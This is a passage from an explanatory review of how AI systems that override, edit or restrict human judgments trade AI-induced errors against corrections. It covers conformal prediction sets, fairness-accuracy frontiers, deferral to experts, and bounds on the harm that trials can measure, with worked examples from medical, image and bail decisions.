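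The guarantees also fail if new cases differ from old ones. For example, doctors might write shorter lists once they learn that the AI will add to them. Noorani and colleagues therefore offer an online version, which adjusts the cutoffs after each case, once the right answer is known. If the AI strikes a right answer from the person's list, the cutoff for the person's entries loosens by *η*(1 − *ε*), where *η* sets the step size. If the AI keeps the right answer, the cutoff tightens by *ηε*. With a harm cap of 5%, a loosening step is 19 times as large as a tightening step, so the two balance when the AI strikes one right answer in 20. The cutoff for additions follows the same rule, with *δ* in place of *ε*.

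After *N* cases in which the person's list contained the truth, the share of right answers that the AI struck differs from *ε* by at most

(1 + *η* max(*ε*, 1 − *ε*)) ÷ (*ηN*).

If *ε* and *η* are both 5%, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 such cases and 0.2 points after 10,000. This holds for any sequence of cases, no matter how people behave, because repeated errors loosen the cutoff until the AI lists every possible answer. The bound applies to the running average, so the AI may still exceed the cap for a while. Larger steps let the AI adapt faster but make the lists' length less stable.

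In simulations where the cases or the human lists changed over time, the online version stayed close to its targets, while the version with cutoffs fixed in advance drifted away. Noorani and colleagues have since extended the online version to conversations, where the AI's earlier lists can influence the person's later ones.

### Results with pictures and diagnoses

Noorani and colleagues tested the framework on ImageNet-16H, a set of noise-distorted pictures that people had sorted into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle. They built each human list from the most common answers among several people who saw the same picture, so a list of two reflects a group's judgment rather than one person's. The table shows results for the noisiest pictures, with a harm cap of 5% and a target correction rate of 70%. Each cell gives the coverage and the average number of entries.

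| Human list | People alone | Human list edited by the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 80%, 2.00 entries | 90%, 1.49 entries | 91%, 1.65 entries |
| One answer | 72%, 1.00 entry | 88%, 1.36 entries | 88%, 1.48 entries |

When people listed two answers, the AI improved the lists by removing wrong answers and adding correct ones that people had missed. When they listed only one, the lists had to get longer to increase coverage. In both cases, the edited lists were shorter than the AI's own lists at about the same coverage, so the human answers helped.

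The accounting identity for accuracy also applies to coverage. Out of 1,000 pictures, the human lists of two include the correct answer for 801. A harm rate of 5% removes it from 40 of these lists, and a correction rate of 70% adds it to 139 of the 199 lists that lacked it. The total is 900, close to the reported 902. The published table lists the 70% under *δ*, which in the formulas is the share of missed answers that may stay missed. If 70% of them had stayed missed, coverage would have been 82%, so the column must give the correction rate, 1 − *δ*.

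A second experiment used synthetic patient records and no doctors. The "human" lists came from the ranked diagnoses supplied with each record. The top diagnosis alone was right for 71% of patients. With a harm cap of 2% and a target correction rate of 70%, GPT-5, a stronger OpenAI model from 2025, raised coverage to 91% with an average of 1.59 diagnoses per list. Under the same settings, GPT-4o reached 90% with an average of 2.84. On their own, GPT-5 averaged 1.76 diagnoses for 91% coverage, and GPT-4o averaged 4.64 for 88%.

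The initial lists of the top two diagnoses included the correct one for 87% of patients and averaged 1.95 entries. GPT-5 raised coverage to 93% and cut the average length to 1.65 entries. GPT-4o, the weaker model, also reached 93%, but its lists averaged 3.14 entries. It too could recover missed diagnoses, but it was worse at choosing which entries to leave out.

### Longer lists instead of lost corrections

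Whatever it knows, an AI can always meet both the harm cap and the correction requirement by listing every possible answer, because that list always includes the true one. When the harm cap becomes stricter, the AI can therefore keep its correction rate constant by listing more answers.

An AI could match the experiment's 5% harm rate and 70% correction rate without using the pictures. Starting from one human answer, it could remove that answer at random 5% of the time and add each of the 15 other categories with a probability of 70%. Its lists would average about 11.5 entries, while the AI in the experiment achieved the same rates with an average of 1.36.

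Each further gain in corrections brings a larger increase in AI-induced errors, as it does on the frontier for single answers. The table shows further results for GPT-4o on the synthetic patients, starting from the top two diagnoses and with a harm cap of 1%.

| Target correction rate | Coverage | Average entries per list |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 2.47 |
| 45% | 93% | 3.14 |
| 50% | 93% | 3.41 |
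| 55% | 94% | 3.69 |

The original lists missed the correct diagnosis for only 13% of patients, so raising the correction rate by ten percentage points helps just 13 patients in 1,000. If the AI hits its targets exactly, raising the correction rate from 30% to 45% requires about 34 extra entries for each additional diagnosis recovered, and raising it from 45% to 55% requires about 42.

Tightening the harm cap lengthened the lists much less in this experiment. When GPT-4o started from a single diagnosis and aimed to correct 65% of the misses, lowering the harm cap from 2% to 1% increased the average list from 2.51 to 2.56 entries. Keeping a right answer usually requires only one entry because the person has already named it, while finding an answer the person missed means searching among all the others.

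### Picking one answer from the list

Some decisions don't require a single answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) recounts interviews in which clinicians described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A doctor checking whether a drug is safe may only need to confirm that no dangerous condition is on the list, so an extra harmless entry matters little.

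When someone must choose one answer from a list, the benefit of the list depends on how well they choose. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two hypothetical users. An expert verifier recognises the truth whenever it is on the list, so their accuracy equals the coverage, regardless of the list's length. A random guesser picks an entry at random, so each extra wrong entry lowers their chance of being right.

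In the picture experiment, the AI started from one human answer and raised coverage from 72% to 88%. An expert verifier would gain all 16 points. The lists averaged 1.36 entries, so if every list has one or two entries and both lengths have the same coverage, 36% of the lists have two. Someone who picked at random from each list would then be right about 72% of the time, no more often than the people were without the AI.

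Real users presumably fall between these extremes. A doctor who names the right diagnosis may switch to a wrong one that the AI adds. This is an AI-induced error, even though the AI kept the right diagnosis on the list and stayed within its harm cap. A doctor choosing between the original answer and the AI's addition faces the same tradeoff as an AI deciding whether to override, but can also use knowledge of the patient that the AI lacks.

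Longer lists can also make software that acts on them perform worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) tested a cautious rule that picks the action with the best worst case across the list. In tutoring, where the right teaching strategy is often unclear, the lists were often long, which could make the rule perform worse. Accepting a higher error rate would shorten the lists but make them less reliable.

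### When people must choose from the AI's list

Some systems require people to pick an answer from the AI's list. A person who had a wrong answer in mind must choose again if it isn't listed, so the list can correct mistakes even if the person doesn't know when to trust the AI. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested this with 2,751 people who classified noisy pictures. People alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84.8% of the time. People did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could also give an answer outside it.

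The restriction does harm when the list leaves out a right answer that the person would have given. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines how often this happens and how to limit it. In the systems it studies, the AI always lists its top answer and adds every other answer whose probability passes a threshold. The strictest threshold leaves only the top answer, which amounts to an automatic override, while the loosest leaves every answer, as if there were no AI. The threshold the designer chooses is the operating point.

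To measure harm, a designer would need to know how the same person would answer the same case with and without the list. Straitouri and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that a person who would pick the correct answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. Working without the AI is like choosing from a list of every answer. So someone who is right alone stays right whenever the list includes the correct answer, and the system does harm only when the person is right alone and the list omits it. The designer can count these cases from unaided answers, before anyone uses the system.

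No experiment can confirm this assumption, because a person who has answered a question can't answer it again as if for the first time. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*: on average, people are at least as likely to pick the correct answer from a shorter list, provided the list contains it. Researchers can test this by giving different people lists of different lengths. In data from the 2,751 participants, it held as long as the pictures weren't too easy.

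Interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, gives only a range for the harm. Suppose that people working alone classify 770 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The AI's lists omit the correct answer for 50 pictures, including 30 that people would have got right alone. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm is exactly those 30 answers. The lists contain the correct answer for the other 950 pictures, and people alone would get 210 of these wrong. Under interventional monotonicity, people using the lists also get at most 210 of the 950 wrong, but they could make their mistakes on different pictures. In the worst case, they correct all 210 original mistakes and make 210 new ones, so the total harm is between 30 and 240 answers.

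This range is often too wide to be useful. A list of every possible answer can't cause harm, because it changes nothing, yet the upper limit for such a list equals the people's own error rate. For one of the five AI classifiers that Straitouri and colleagues tested, the upper limit was about 23% at every operating point, so a designer who relied on it couldn't guarantee a cap of even 20%. A useful cap therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can test. Harm is also hard to measure for other kinds of AI advice.

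If the stronger assumption holds, longer lists can only reduce harm, and this makes a cap easy to set. Straitouri and colleagues use *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal calibration from coverage to other kinds of error. The designer takes *n* past cases with unaided answers and counts how many right answers each operating point would exclude. An operating point is acceptable if

(number of right answers excluded + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ cap.

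With 199 past cases, a 5% cap allows nine exclusions and a 1% cap allows one. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next case will be harmful, which makes the method conservative when data are scarce. The cap applies to all cases, not just those that people get right alone. For people who are right 77% of the time, a 1% cap on all cases is a cap of about 1.3% on the harm rate.

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet-16H. They used a statistical model to estimate how accurate people would be with the lists, then checked the estimates for one classifier against 194,407 choices that people had made from real lists. The two sets of figures differed somewhat but followed the same trend. Every system that removed any answers did some harm. With harm capped at 1%, the method ruled out the most accurate systems. Part of this loss seems to come from limited data, because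 with larger calibration sets the method more often accepted systems with harm close to 1%, around where accuracy was highest. On easier pictures, which people alone classified correctly 86% or 90% of the time, the cap barely reduced accuracy.

When people must choose from the list, a tighter harm cap requires longer lists, just as it does in Noorani and colleagues' framework. But here the longer lists reduce corrections, because they put back wrong answers that the shorter lists had removed. A designer could keep the list from ever excluding a person's right answer by asking for their answer first and always adding it. But people who were wrong could then keep their answers, and the system would lose the corrections it made by removing them. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that lists might do less harm if designers accounted for which mistakes the person and the AI have in common.

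## What do results on fairness constraints show?

Research on algorithmic fairness studies what a decision-maker loses by limiting the errors that fall on one group of people. A harm cap similarly limits errors in the cases that people would have got right alone. If we treat these cases and the ones people would have got wrong as two groups, the main theorem about fairness and accuracy gives the same frontier as the theory of statistical tests. Fairness research also shows that the same cap can leave one social group with far fewer corrections than another, a difference that a single harm rate doesn't measure.

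### The fairness-accuracy frontier

In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) study an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, about members of two groups, Red and Blue. Each group's error is its average loss, such as the share of its members who get the wrong decision. One algorithm beats another if neither group's error nor the gap between the two errors is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of error pairs that no available algorithm beats.

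People with very different values would all choose a point on this frontier, though probably not the same one. One person might want the fewest errors overall, another might want to protect the worse-off group, and a third might care mainly about the gap.

The frontier's shape depends on which group has the lower error under the algorithm that is best for Red and under the one that is best for Blue. If each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm, the inputs are *group-balanced*. The frontier then runs from one of these algorithms to the other, and reducing Red's errors along it increases Blue's. If the same group has the lower error under both algorithms, the inputs are *group-skewed*, and the frontier can include an extra stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the gap between them shrinks.

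Suppose a test shows the right decision for every Red patient but for only 60% of Blue patients. With the test, the error rates are 0% for Red and 40% for Blue. Without it, the algorithm can only guess, and both error rates are 50%. Both groups do better with the test, but someone who cares only about the gap between their error rates would discard it. Liang and colleagues prove that fairness can justify making both groups worse off only if the inputs are group-skewed.

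One skewed case came from the records of 48,784 patients, where algorithms predicted who would have more than six active chronic illnesses the following year. The algorithm that was best for Black patients misclassified 4.2% of them and 1.9% of White patients. The one that was best for White patients misclassified 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. In a second dataset, of 101,766 diabetes care records, algorithms predicted which patients would return to hospital. The error rates for women and men were both about 39% whichever group the algorithm favoured, so fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted.

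If the algorithm can use group identity, it can apply a separate rule to each group and give both groups their lowest possible errors at once. The frontier is then a straight line along which the worse-off group keeps its lowest possible error, and the gap narrows only because the other group's error rises.

### Right and wrong judgments as two groups

Liang and colleagues don't discuss AI systems that override people, so this application of their theorem is an inference. One group contains every case in which the unaided judgment is right, and the other contains every case in which it is wrong. The algorithm decides whether to override the judgment. Its error in the first group is the harm rate. Its error in the second is the share of mistakes that remain, or one minus the correction rate.

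With two possible answers, never overriding is best for the first group and always overriding is best for the second.

| | Error among right judgments | Error among wrong judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | 0% | 100% |
| Always override | 100% | 0% |

However weak the AI's evidence is, each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, so the problem is group-balanced. (With perfect evidence, a single rule brings both errors to zero, which Liang and colleagues also classify as balanced.) AI-induced errors and missed corrections therefore never rise together along the frontier. A harm cap can justify giving up corrections to reduce harm, but nothing in this framework justifies a system that does more harm and makes fewer corrections than another available one.

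The best algorithms for the two problems also match. Liang and colleagues start from the algorithm that is best for one group and switch its decisions for one kind of case at a time, beginning where a switch helps the other group most per unit of harm to the first. For overrides, the starting point is never overriding, and the ratio of help to harm is the likelihood ratio, so the order is the same as under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. This agreement is reassuring but isn't independent evidence, because both results solve the same problem of how best to use a limited allowance of errors.

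With more than two possible answers, the problem can become skewed. Suppose an AI can verify half of the person's right answers beyond doubt, and its best alternative is right for only 40% of the person's mistakes. If it overrides every answer it can't verify, it spoils 50% of the right answers and leaves 60% of the mistakes uncorrected. The error is then lower for right answers than for wrong ones, even under the rule that is best for wrong ones. The frontier therefore gains a stretch along which the AI also replaces answers it has verified. This corrects no mistakes and raises the error for right answers to 60% as well.

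Nobody would want such a system. A gap between the errors of two social groups may matter in itself, but a gap between the harm rate and the share of missed corrections doesn't. The comparison is therefore useful only for the part of the frontier where reducing one kind of error increases the other.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In most fairness problems, someone knows which group each person belongs to. Here, the AI has to infer whether the person's unaided judgment is right. If this were known, the AI could override every wrong answer and leave every right one alone, and the tradeoff would disappear.

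This difference affects what people can do about the conflict. A tradeoff between social groups often arises because a law or policy requires the same model for everyone. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex and is commonly interpreted as ruling out separate models for different groups. Legislators could change such a rule, but changing a rule would not help an AI identify which of a doctor's diagnoses are wrong.

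The closest parallel to the override problem is an algorithm that isn't given group identity but can predict it from other inputs. Liang and colleagues mention research in which people's purchases predicted their gender almost perfectly. Evidence that a person has made a mistake plays the same role as those inputs, and the better the evidence, the smaller the conflict.

Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who controls an algorithm's inputs while someone else chooses the algorithm to maximise accuracy. By blurring the inputs, the regulator can reach any point on the frontier that the other party prefers to having no information. The same method could enforce a harm cap. In the worked example with people who are right 80% of the time, a developer interested only in accuracy would choose a harm rate of 4.7%. If the regulator revealed only whether each score was above 2.33, the developer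 would still override the answers above that line, because doing so raises accuracy by 3.3 points, but the harm rate would fall to 1%. The regulator would have to control the information that reaches the system, which may be harder than checking the system's results.

### Estimating the frontier from limited data

So far, the designer has known exactly how often each kind of evidence occurs in each group. Fallah and colleagues study what happens when the designer must estimate these frequencies from a limited number of records. In their setting, a single linear model predicts a number, such as a financial loss, for members of both groups. The designer chooses a weight for each group's error and tries to minimise the weighted total.

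Fallah and colleagues find that errors in estimating a model can harm one group much more than the other. At the best possible model, a small change that helps one group hurts the other, and the two effects almost cancel in the weighted total. An estimated model that is slightly off may therefore look nearly as good as the ideal one, even if it shifts errors from one group to the other. They show that similar distortions arise in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

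When a designer tunes an AI that overrides people for accuracy, it can also miss a harm cap by a wide margin, even if its accuracy is close to the maximum. In the worked example, accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 1.67. If a designer with limited data sets the threshold at 1.5 instead, accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, but the harm rate rises from 4.7% to 6.7%. In every 1,000 decisions, the AI induces about 16 more errors and makes about 14 more corrections.

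More data reduces the problem, but slowly. Fallah and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the estimated and ideal errors that holds for all weights at once. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records.

The analysis also covers how to divide a fixed number of records between the groups. The designer should generally collect more from the group that has more weight in the objective and from the group whose outcomes are noisier. A more even split is better if the two groups need very different models and the designer must also estimate how their characteristics are distributed. This advice is hard to apply to right and wrong judgments. A lender can collect more records on one group of borrowers, but a hospital can't select wrong diagnoses to study until it has established the correct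 ones.

### Meeting several limits at once

A designer may want one system to limit harm, keep error rates similar across social groups and avoid overloading human experts. Charusaie and Samadi prove a general version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma that can handle all these limits together. It gives each limit a weight, and lowers an option's score by that weight times how much of the limit the option uses up. The limits can also cover errors on one particular answer and the system's decisions on cases unlike those in its training data.

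Suppose a system that approves or rejects loans must approve similar shares of Red and Blue applicants, a requirement called *demographic parity*. Without this requirement, it would approve a larger share of Red applicants than Blue, so the solution applies a penalty of 0.10 to each Red approval. One Red applicant has a 60% chance of repaying. A human expert has a 58% chance of judging this applicant correctly and a 30% chance of approving the loan.

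| Option | Chance of being right | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System approves | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| System rejects | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Human decides | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Because of the fairness limit, the system passes the case to the expert instead of approving the loan itself. The expert is slightly less likely to be right but also less likely to approve. The limit therefore affects both the system's own decisions and which cases it hands over.

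A fair model and a fair human can still form an unfair system, depending on which cases go to whom, so Charusaie and Samadi design the system as a whole instead of adding a fairness rule to each part separately. They also warn against training a system on past cases labeled only "defer" or "don't defer", because those labels don't record whether the human and the model were each right. They construct two populations that produce the same labels but need different rules. The best rule for each population is wrong at most a third of the time on that population, but two thirds of the time on the other.

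The first test used COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants, to predict whether they would reoffend. For 1,000 of the cases, people had also made predictions after reading a description of the defendant. The method achieved smaller differences between White and non-White defendants than two earlier methods, but it wasn't necessarily more accurate when those differences didn't matter. A second test used census data to predict income, with a simulated expert who was right about 85% of White people and 60% of others. The system stayed within its fairness limits on new data, and its accuracy rose as the limits loosened. Because the expert was simulated, this test shows that the calculation works but not how the method would perform with real experts.

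Capping harm separately for each of two social groups adds two limits, each with its own penalty weight. If the AI can use group identity, this amounts to a separate override threshold for each group.

### The same harm cap in two social groups

An AI's evidence may be better for some groups than for others. Some algorithms use health care costs to estimate how ill people are, but Liang and colleagues cite a finding that these costs predict the needs of White patients better than those of Black patients. An AI that relied on such data would be worse at spotting doctors' mistakes about Black patients.

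Suppose the AI's scores for right and wrong human answers follow bell curves as in the worked example, but their centres are 2.5 apart in group A and 1 apart in group B. People are right 80% of the time in both groups. The table compares three ways of setting the thresholds. The last two columns give the net number of answers the AI corrects per 1,000 decisions.

| Rule | A: harm, corrections | B: harm, corrections | Net gain in A | Net gain in B |
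|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harm cap in each group | 5%, 80% | 5%, 26% | +121 | +12 |
| Raise B's corrections to A's rate | 5%, 80% | 44%, 80% | +121 | −193 |
| Lower A's corrections to B's rate | 0.1%, 26% | 5%, 26% | +51 | +12 |

Under equal harm caps, the AI corrects 80% of the mistakes in group A but only 26% in group B. To correct 80% in group B as well, it would have to make 44% of the right answers there wrong, which would leave the group much worse off than without the AI. Lowering corrections in group A also closes the gap, but it helps nobody in group B. The AI can equalize both harm rates and correction rates only if it ignores some of its evidence about group A or overrides everyone or no one.

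Accuracy follows the pattern that Liang and colleagues describe for known groups. If the AI uses the most accurate threshold for each group, the final decisions are wrong 7.7% of the time in group A and 18.6% in group B. Group B's error rate is the lowest possible with the available evidence, so the gap can narrow only if decisions about group A become less accurate.

A single cap on the average harm rate can widen the difference in corrections between two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and the designer caps the average harm rate across both at 1%. The rule that makes the most corrections under this cap allows a harm rate of 1.7% in group A and 0.3% in group B. It corrects 64% of the mistakes in A and only 4% in B. Separate caps of 1% would correct 57% in A and 9% in B. The combined cap therefore produces slightly more corrections in total, but fewer in B, which already had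 fewer than A under separate caps.

Better evidence about group B could let the AI make more corrections for that group without causing more harm. If the AI learned from too few records of group B, more records would help. But if the records are less informative about group B, collecting more of the same kind won't improve the trade-off between corrections and harm, and the designer needs better measurements.

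### When the average improves but a group does not

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study whether everyone can share in the benefits of complementarity, where a human-algorithm team makes smaller errors than either member alone. They divide cases into types and assume that, within each type, the team's error lies between the human's and the algorithm's. In one of their examples, doctors rate the severity of a disease in grades from 0 to 5, and the patients are split evenly between two types. The table gives the average error in grades.

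| Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second type | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor and the algorithm together perform better on average than either does alone, and their errors are almost equal for the two types of patient. But patients of the second type get worse ratings than they would from the doctor alone.

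Donahue and colleagues prove that a team of a human and an algorithm cannot achieve complementarity and also improve on the human for every type of case. The team's error on each type lies between the human's and the algorithm's. If the team beat the human on every type, the algorithm would too, and the team could not beat the algorithm on any type. The team therefore couldn't beat the algorithm on average, which complementarity requires.

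They summarise this result as showing that at least one group does worse than with the human alone, but the proof shows only that at least one group doesn't gain. In the example, a doctor who followed the algorithm for the first type of patient and ignored it for the second would have errors of 0.20 and 0.35. The average would be 0.275, and patients of the second type would be no worse off than before. A harm cap for each type could push a system towards this selective use of the algorithm, if someone can tell the types apart.

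Complementarity can also widen the gap in error between groups. In another example with three types of case, the gap between the highest and lowest error is 0.80 for the human, 0.83 for the algorithm and 0.84 for the team, even though the team has the lowest average error. Donahue and colleagues show that this can't happen if the human is at least as good as the algorithm on either the type where the team does worst or the type where it does best, and the algorithm is at least as good as the human on the other. The team's gap then can't exceed the larger of the two individual gaps.

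The types in these results do not have to match social groups. If women and men each include equal shares of the two types of patient in the table, the average error falls from 0.75 to 0.45 for both, and neither group loses from the doctor's use of the algorithm. But if all the patients of the second type belong to one social group, that group bears the whole loss.

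## Which harm rate is limited, and can it be measured?

The meaning of "at most 5% harm" depends on what the 5% is a share of. A cap can limit the share of correct unaided judgments that the AI turns into errors, which is the harm rate used so far. It can also limit these errors as a share of all cases, or as a share of the AI's interventions. The same AI can score 5% on one measure and 79% on another. All three measures depend on what people would have answered without the AI, which researchers usually can't observe.

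### What the percentage is a share of

The table applies the AI from the worked example, with a harm rate of 5% and a correction rate of 44%, to 1,000 decisions with two possible answers.

| Right without the AI | Spoiled | Fixed | Spoiled, as a share of right judgments | As a share of all cases | As a share of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 88 | 5% | 4% | 31% |
| 97% | 49 | 13 | 5% | 4.9% | 79% |

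A cap on harm as a share of all cases is the most lenient of the three. An AI that intervenes in only 5% of cases meets a 5% cap even if every intervention does harm. In 1,000 decisions, it could override 50 right answers and correct no errors.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities*, point out that their own method has this weakness. It corrects the outputs of AI models that have lost some of their usual inputs, such as a heart-trace model that receives two signals instead of twelve. A correction counts as harmful if it raises the model's loss, a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability, by more than a small tolerance. They used conformal risk control to limit harmful corrections to 20% of all cases, and average harm stayed below that cap on every benchmark. But 17% to 32% of the corrections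 it made were harmful, depending on the benchmark. The corrections still helped overall, turning a right output wrong in 1.3% to 6.4% of cases and a wrong one right in 3.0% to 23.8%.

An AI can meet a cap on harm across all cases without choosing its interventions well. Pham Cong and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where a model identifies events in videos from the sound or the picture alone. When they chose the corrections at random, harm hardly changed (18.3% of cases instead of 17.8%), but accuracy rose by only 5.2 points instead of 8.4. An average can also hide much higher harm in some kinds of case. In an emotion-recognition test where the missing inputs varied, a single threshold kept average harm at about 17%, but harm reached 29% for the worst combination of missing inputs. With a separate threshold for each combination, harm was at most 19% for any of them.

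Someone deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know what share of interventions do harm. When a question has two possible answers, capping this share below 50% also guarantees that the AI fixes more answers than it spoils. The other caps don't guarantee this. But an AI can meet such a cap by fixing more answers, without spoiling any fewer. If the AI that spoils 40 answers and fixes 88 makes another 100 easy corrections, the harmful share of its interventions falls from 31% to 18%, though it still spoils 40 answers.

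### Lower harm can mean less help

A system can reduce its harm on any of these measures by doing less. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines how much help a model loses when designers train it to avoid harm. The models in the study predict features of a lump in a breast ultrasound image, such as its shape and margin, and use them to predict whether the lump is malignant. If a radiologist corrects a feature the model got wrong, the model updates its malignancy prediction, which can become better or worse.

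Lai and colleagues compared training such models to minimise the average loss over the possible corrections with training them to minimise the loss for the worst correction. They gave both kinds of model the same starting predictions and inserted features that experts had recorded. Training for the worst case lowered harm in all 21 comparisons, but useful gain fell by more than harm did in every one. When they trained and tested the models on the same dataset, harm fell by 0.008, 0.020 and 0.039 units of loss on the three datasets, while useful gain fell by 0.017, 0.039 and 0.073.

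The 21 comparisons share data and models, so they are not independent. A separate test on 146 cases found a difference in the same direction but was too small to rule out there being no difference. The result can also depend on the starting predictions. For one type of model, the comparison reversed when both started from the predictions of the model trained for the worst case.

A second experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, shows two ways harm can fall without better corrections. With the starting predictions fixed, a training penalty on harmful corrections left 8.5% of the harm and 9.3% of the useful gain, so the model had mostly learned to respond less to corrections. When the penalty could also affect the starting predictions, harm fell for all 80 sets of features that Lai and colleagues tried. But the predictions were also worse for all 80, and almost all of this loss was present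 before any correction, which left less for corrections to spoil.

Both papers study corrections to models' outputs, not to people's judgments, so they don't show how often AI advice misleads people. But the same arithmetic applies to people. If their unaided accuracy dropped from 80% to 70% and the AI still led them to change 5% of their right answers to wrong ones, induced errors would fall from 4% to 3.5% of all cases, even though the AI would be no safer.

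### How much a trial leaves open

Researchers can run a model on the same case with and without a correction, so they can count the harmful corrections if they know the right answers. But a person can't decide the same case afresh both with and without an AI, so a trial like the one of AI Consult measures only the net effect.

Suppose a trial finds that people are right 80% of the time without an AI and 86% of the time with it. In 1,000 cases, AI-driven corrections must then outnumber AI-induced errors by 60. The table gives the two extremes that fit this result.

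| | Fewest induced errors | Most induced errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 800 | 660 |
| AI-induced errors | 0 | 140 |
| AI-driven corrections | 60 | 200 |
| Errors that remain | 140 | 0 |

Induced errors can't exceed 140, because only 140 final decisions are wrong. So they make up between 0% and 14% of all cases, and corrections make up between 6% and 20%. The harm rate, as a share of right unaided judgments, could be from 0% to 17.5%, and the correction rate from 30% to 100%. The same trial result could come from an AI that induces no errors or from one that exceeds a 15% cap on the harm rate.

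In general, if accuracy is *u* without the AI and *a* with it, induced errors as a share of all cases lie between

max(0, *u* − *a*) and min(*u*, 1 − *a*).

For example, if accuracy in the trial had been 80% in both groups, the AI could have changed up to 20% of all answers from right to wrong and just as many from wrong to right.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) narrows such bounds for treatments and policies by using what researchers know about each case. The table applies the formula separately to two kinds of case in the trial, and the last row shows the average of the results.

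| Cases | Share of cases | Right without the AI | Right with the AI | Possible induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 94% | 1% to 6% |
| Difficult | 20% | 20% | 54% | 0% to 20% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 86% | 0.8% to 8.8% |

The split lowers the upper limit from 14% to 8.8%, because people working alone got few of the difficult cases right and so had few right answers to lose. It also proves that the AI did some harm. Accuracy on routine cases fell by one point, so the AI must have turned right answers into wrong ones in at least 1% of them.

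### Ways to narrow the range

The most direct remedy is to ask people for their answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers can then fill in all four cells of the table for each person. Riedl and Weidmann's participants answered alone first, as did the physicians who diagnosed orthopedic diseases. But answering first may change how people treat the advice, since they may think harder about the case or defend their first answer. The counts therefore describe systems in which people answer first, and software that shows its advice immediately could induce more errors or fewer.

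Having people judge the same case twice, weeks apart, as the radiologists in the aneurysm study did, avoids this problem, but people don't always give the same answer twice, even without an AI. If a radiologist would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 4% of cases on any second reading, those switches would look like AI-induced errors even if the AI had no influence. Researchers can estimate this background rate by having some people do both readings without the AI.

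A randomized comparison leaves people's behavior closer to normal, but beyond the net effect it gives only the kind of range worked out above.

Extra assumptions can narrow that range. Assuming that the AI never spoils a right answer gives exact figures in the example, 0% for induced errors and 6% for corrections, but it assumes what the measurement was meant to find out. The monotonicity assumptions for prediction sets are less sweeping, though they apply only when people must choose from a list. A weaker assumption would be that people using the AI are at least as likely to be right on cases they would get right alone as on cases in general. The AI would then spoil at most 14% of the right answers, which lowers the upper limit on induced errors from 14% to 11.2% of all cases. This assumption seems plausible, since cases that are easy without help tend to be easy with it. Sawant and Stensrud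 (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe medical studies that make similar assumptions about patients, and stress that nobody can test these assumptions.

### An experiment with judges

Someone deciding whether to give people an AI may not need to count the errors it induces if only the net change in each kind of mistake matters. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate that change and how to find out whose priorities it satisfies.

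They applied their method to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit money (cash bail) or can be released on a signature. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses their age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random selection of cases. The analysis covers 1,891 cases from interim data and focuses on new crimes.

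The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, or requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have committed one if released on a signature. Court records don't directly show which bail decisions were unnecessary, because they don't show what people who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature. But randomizing which cases include the recommendation makes it possible to measure its effect on unnecessary bail. Cases with and without the recommendation have, on average, the same share of people who wouldn't commit a crime if released, and the judge either releases these people or requires unnecessary bail. So if the recommendation lowers the share of cases that end in release without a crime by two percentage points, it must raise the share with unnecessary bail by two percentage points.

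To compare decisions with and without the algorithm, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate

loss = (share of releases followed by a crime) + *r* × (share of unnecessary bail decisions),

where *r* is the *loss ratio*, which states how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a release followed by a crime. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, the recommendation prevents 10 releases followed by a crime but leads to 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. It then reduces the loss only if *r* is below one half. Because real estimates are uncertain, the method runs a statistical test at each value of *r*. It reports the ratios at which the data favor decisions with the algorithm, those at which they favor decisions without it, and those at which they favor neither. Readers can look up the result for their own ratio, so the researchers don't have to choose one for them.

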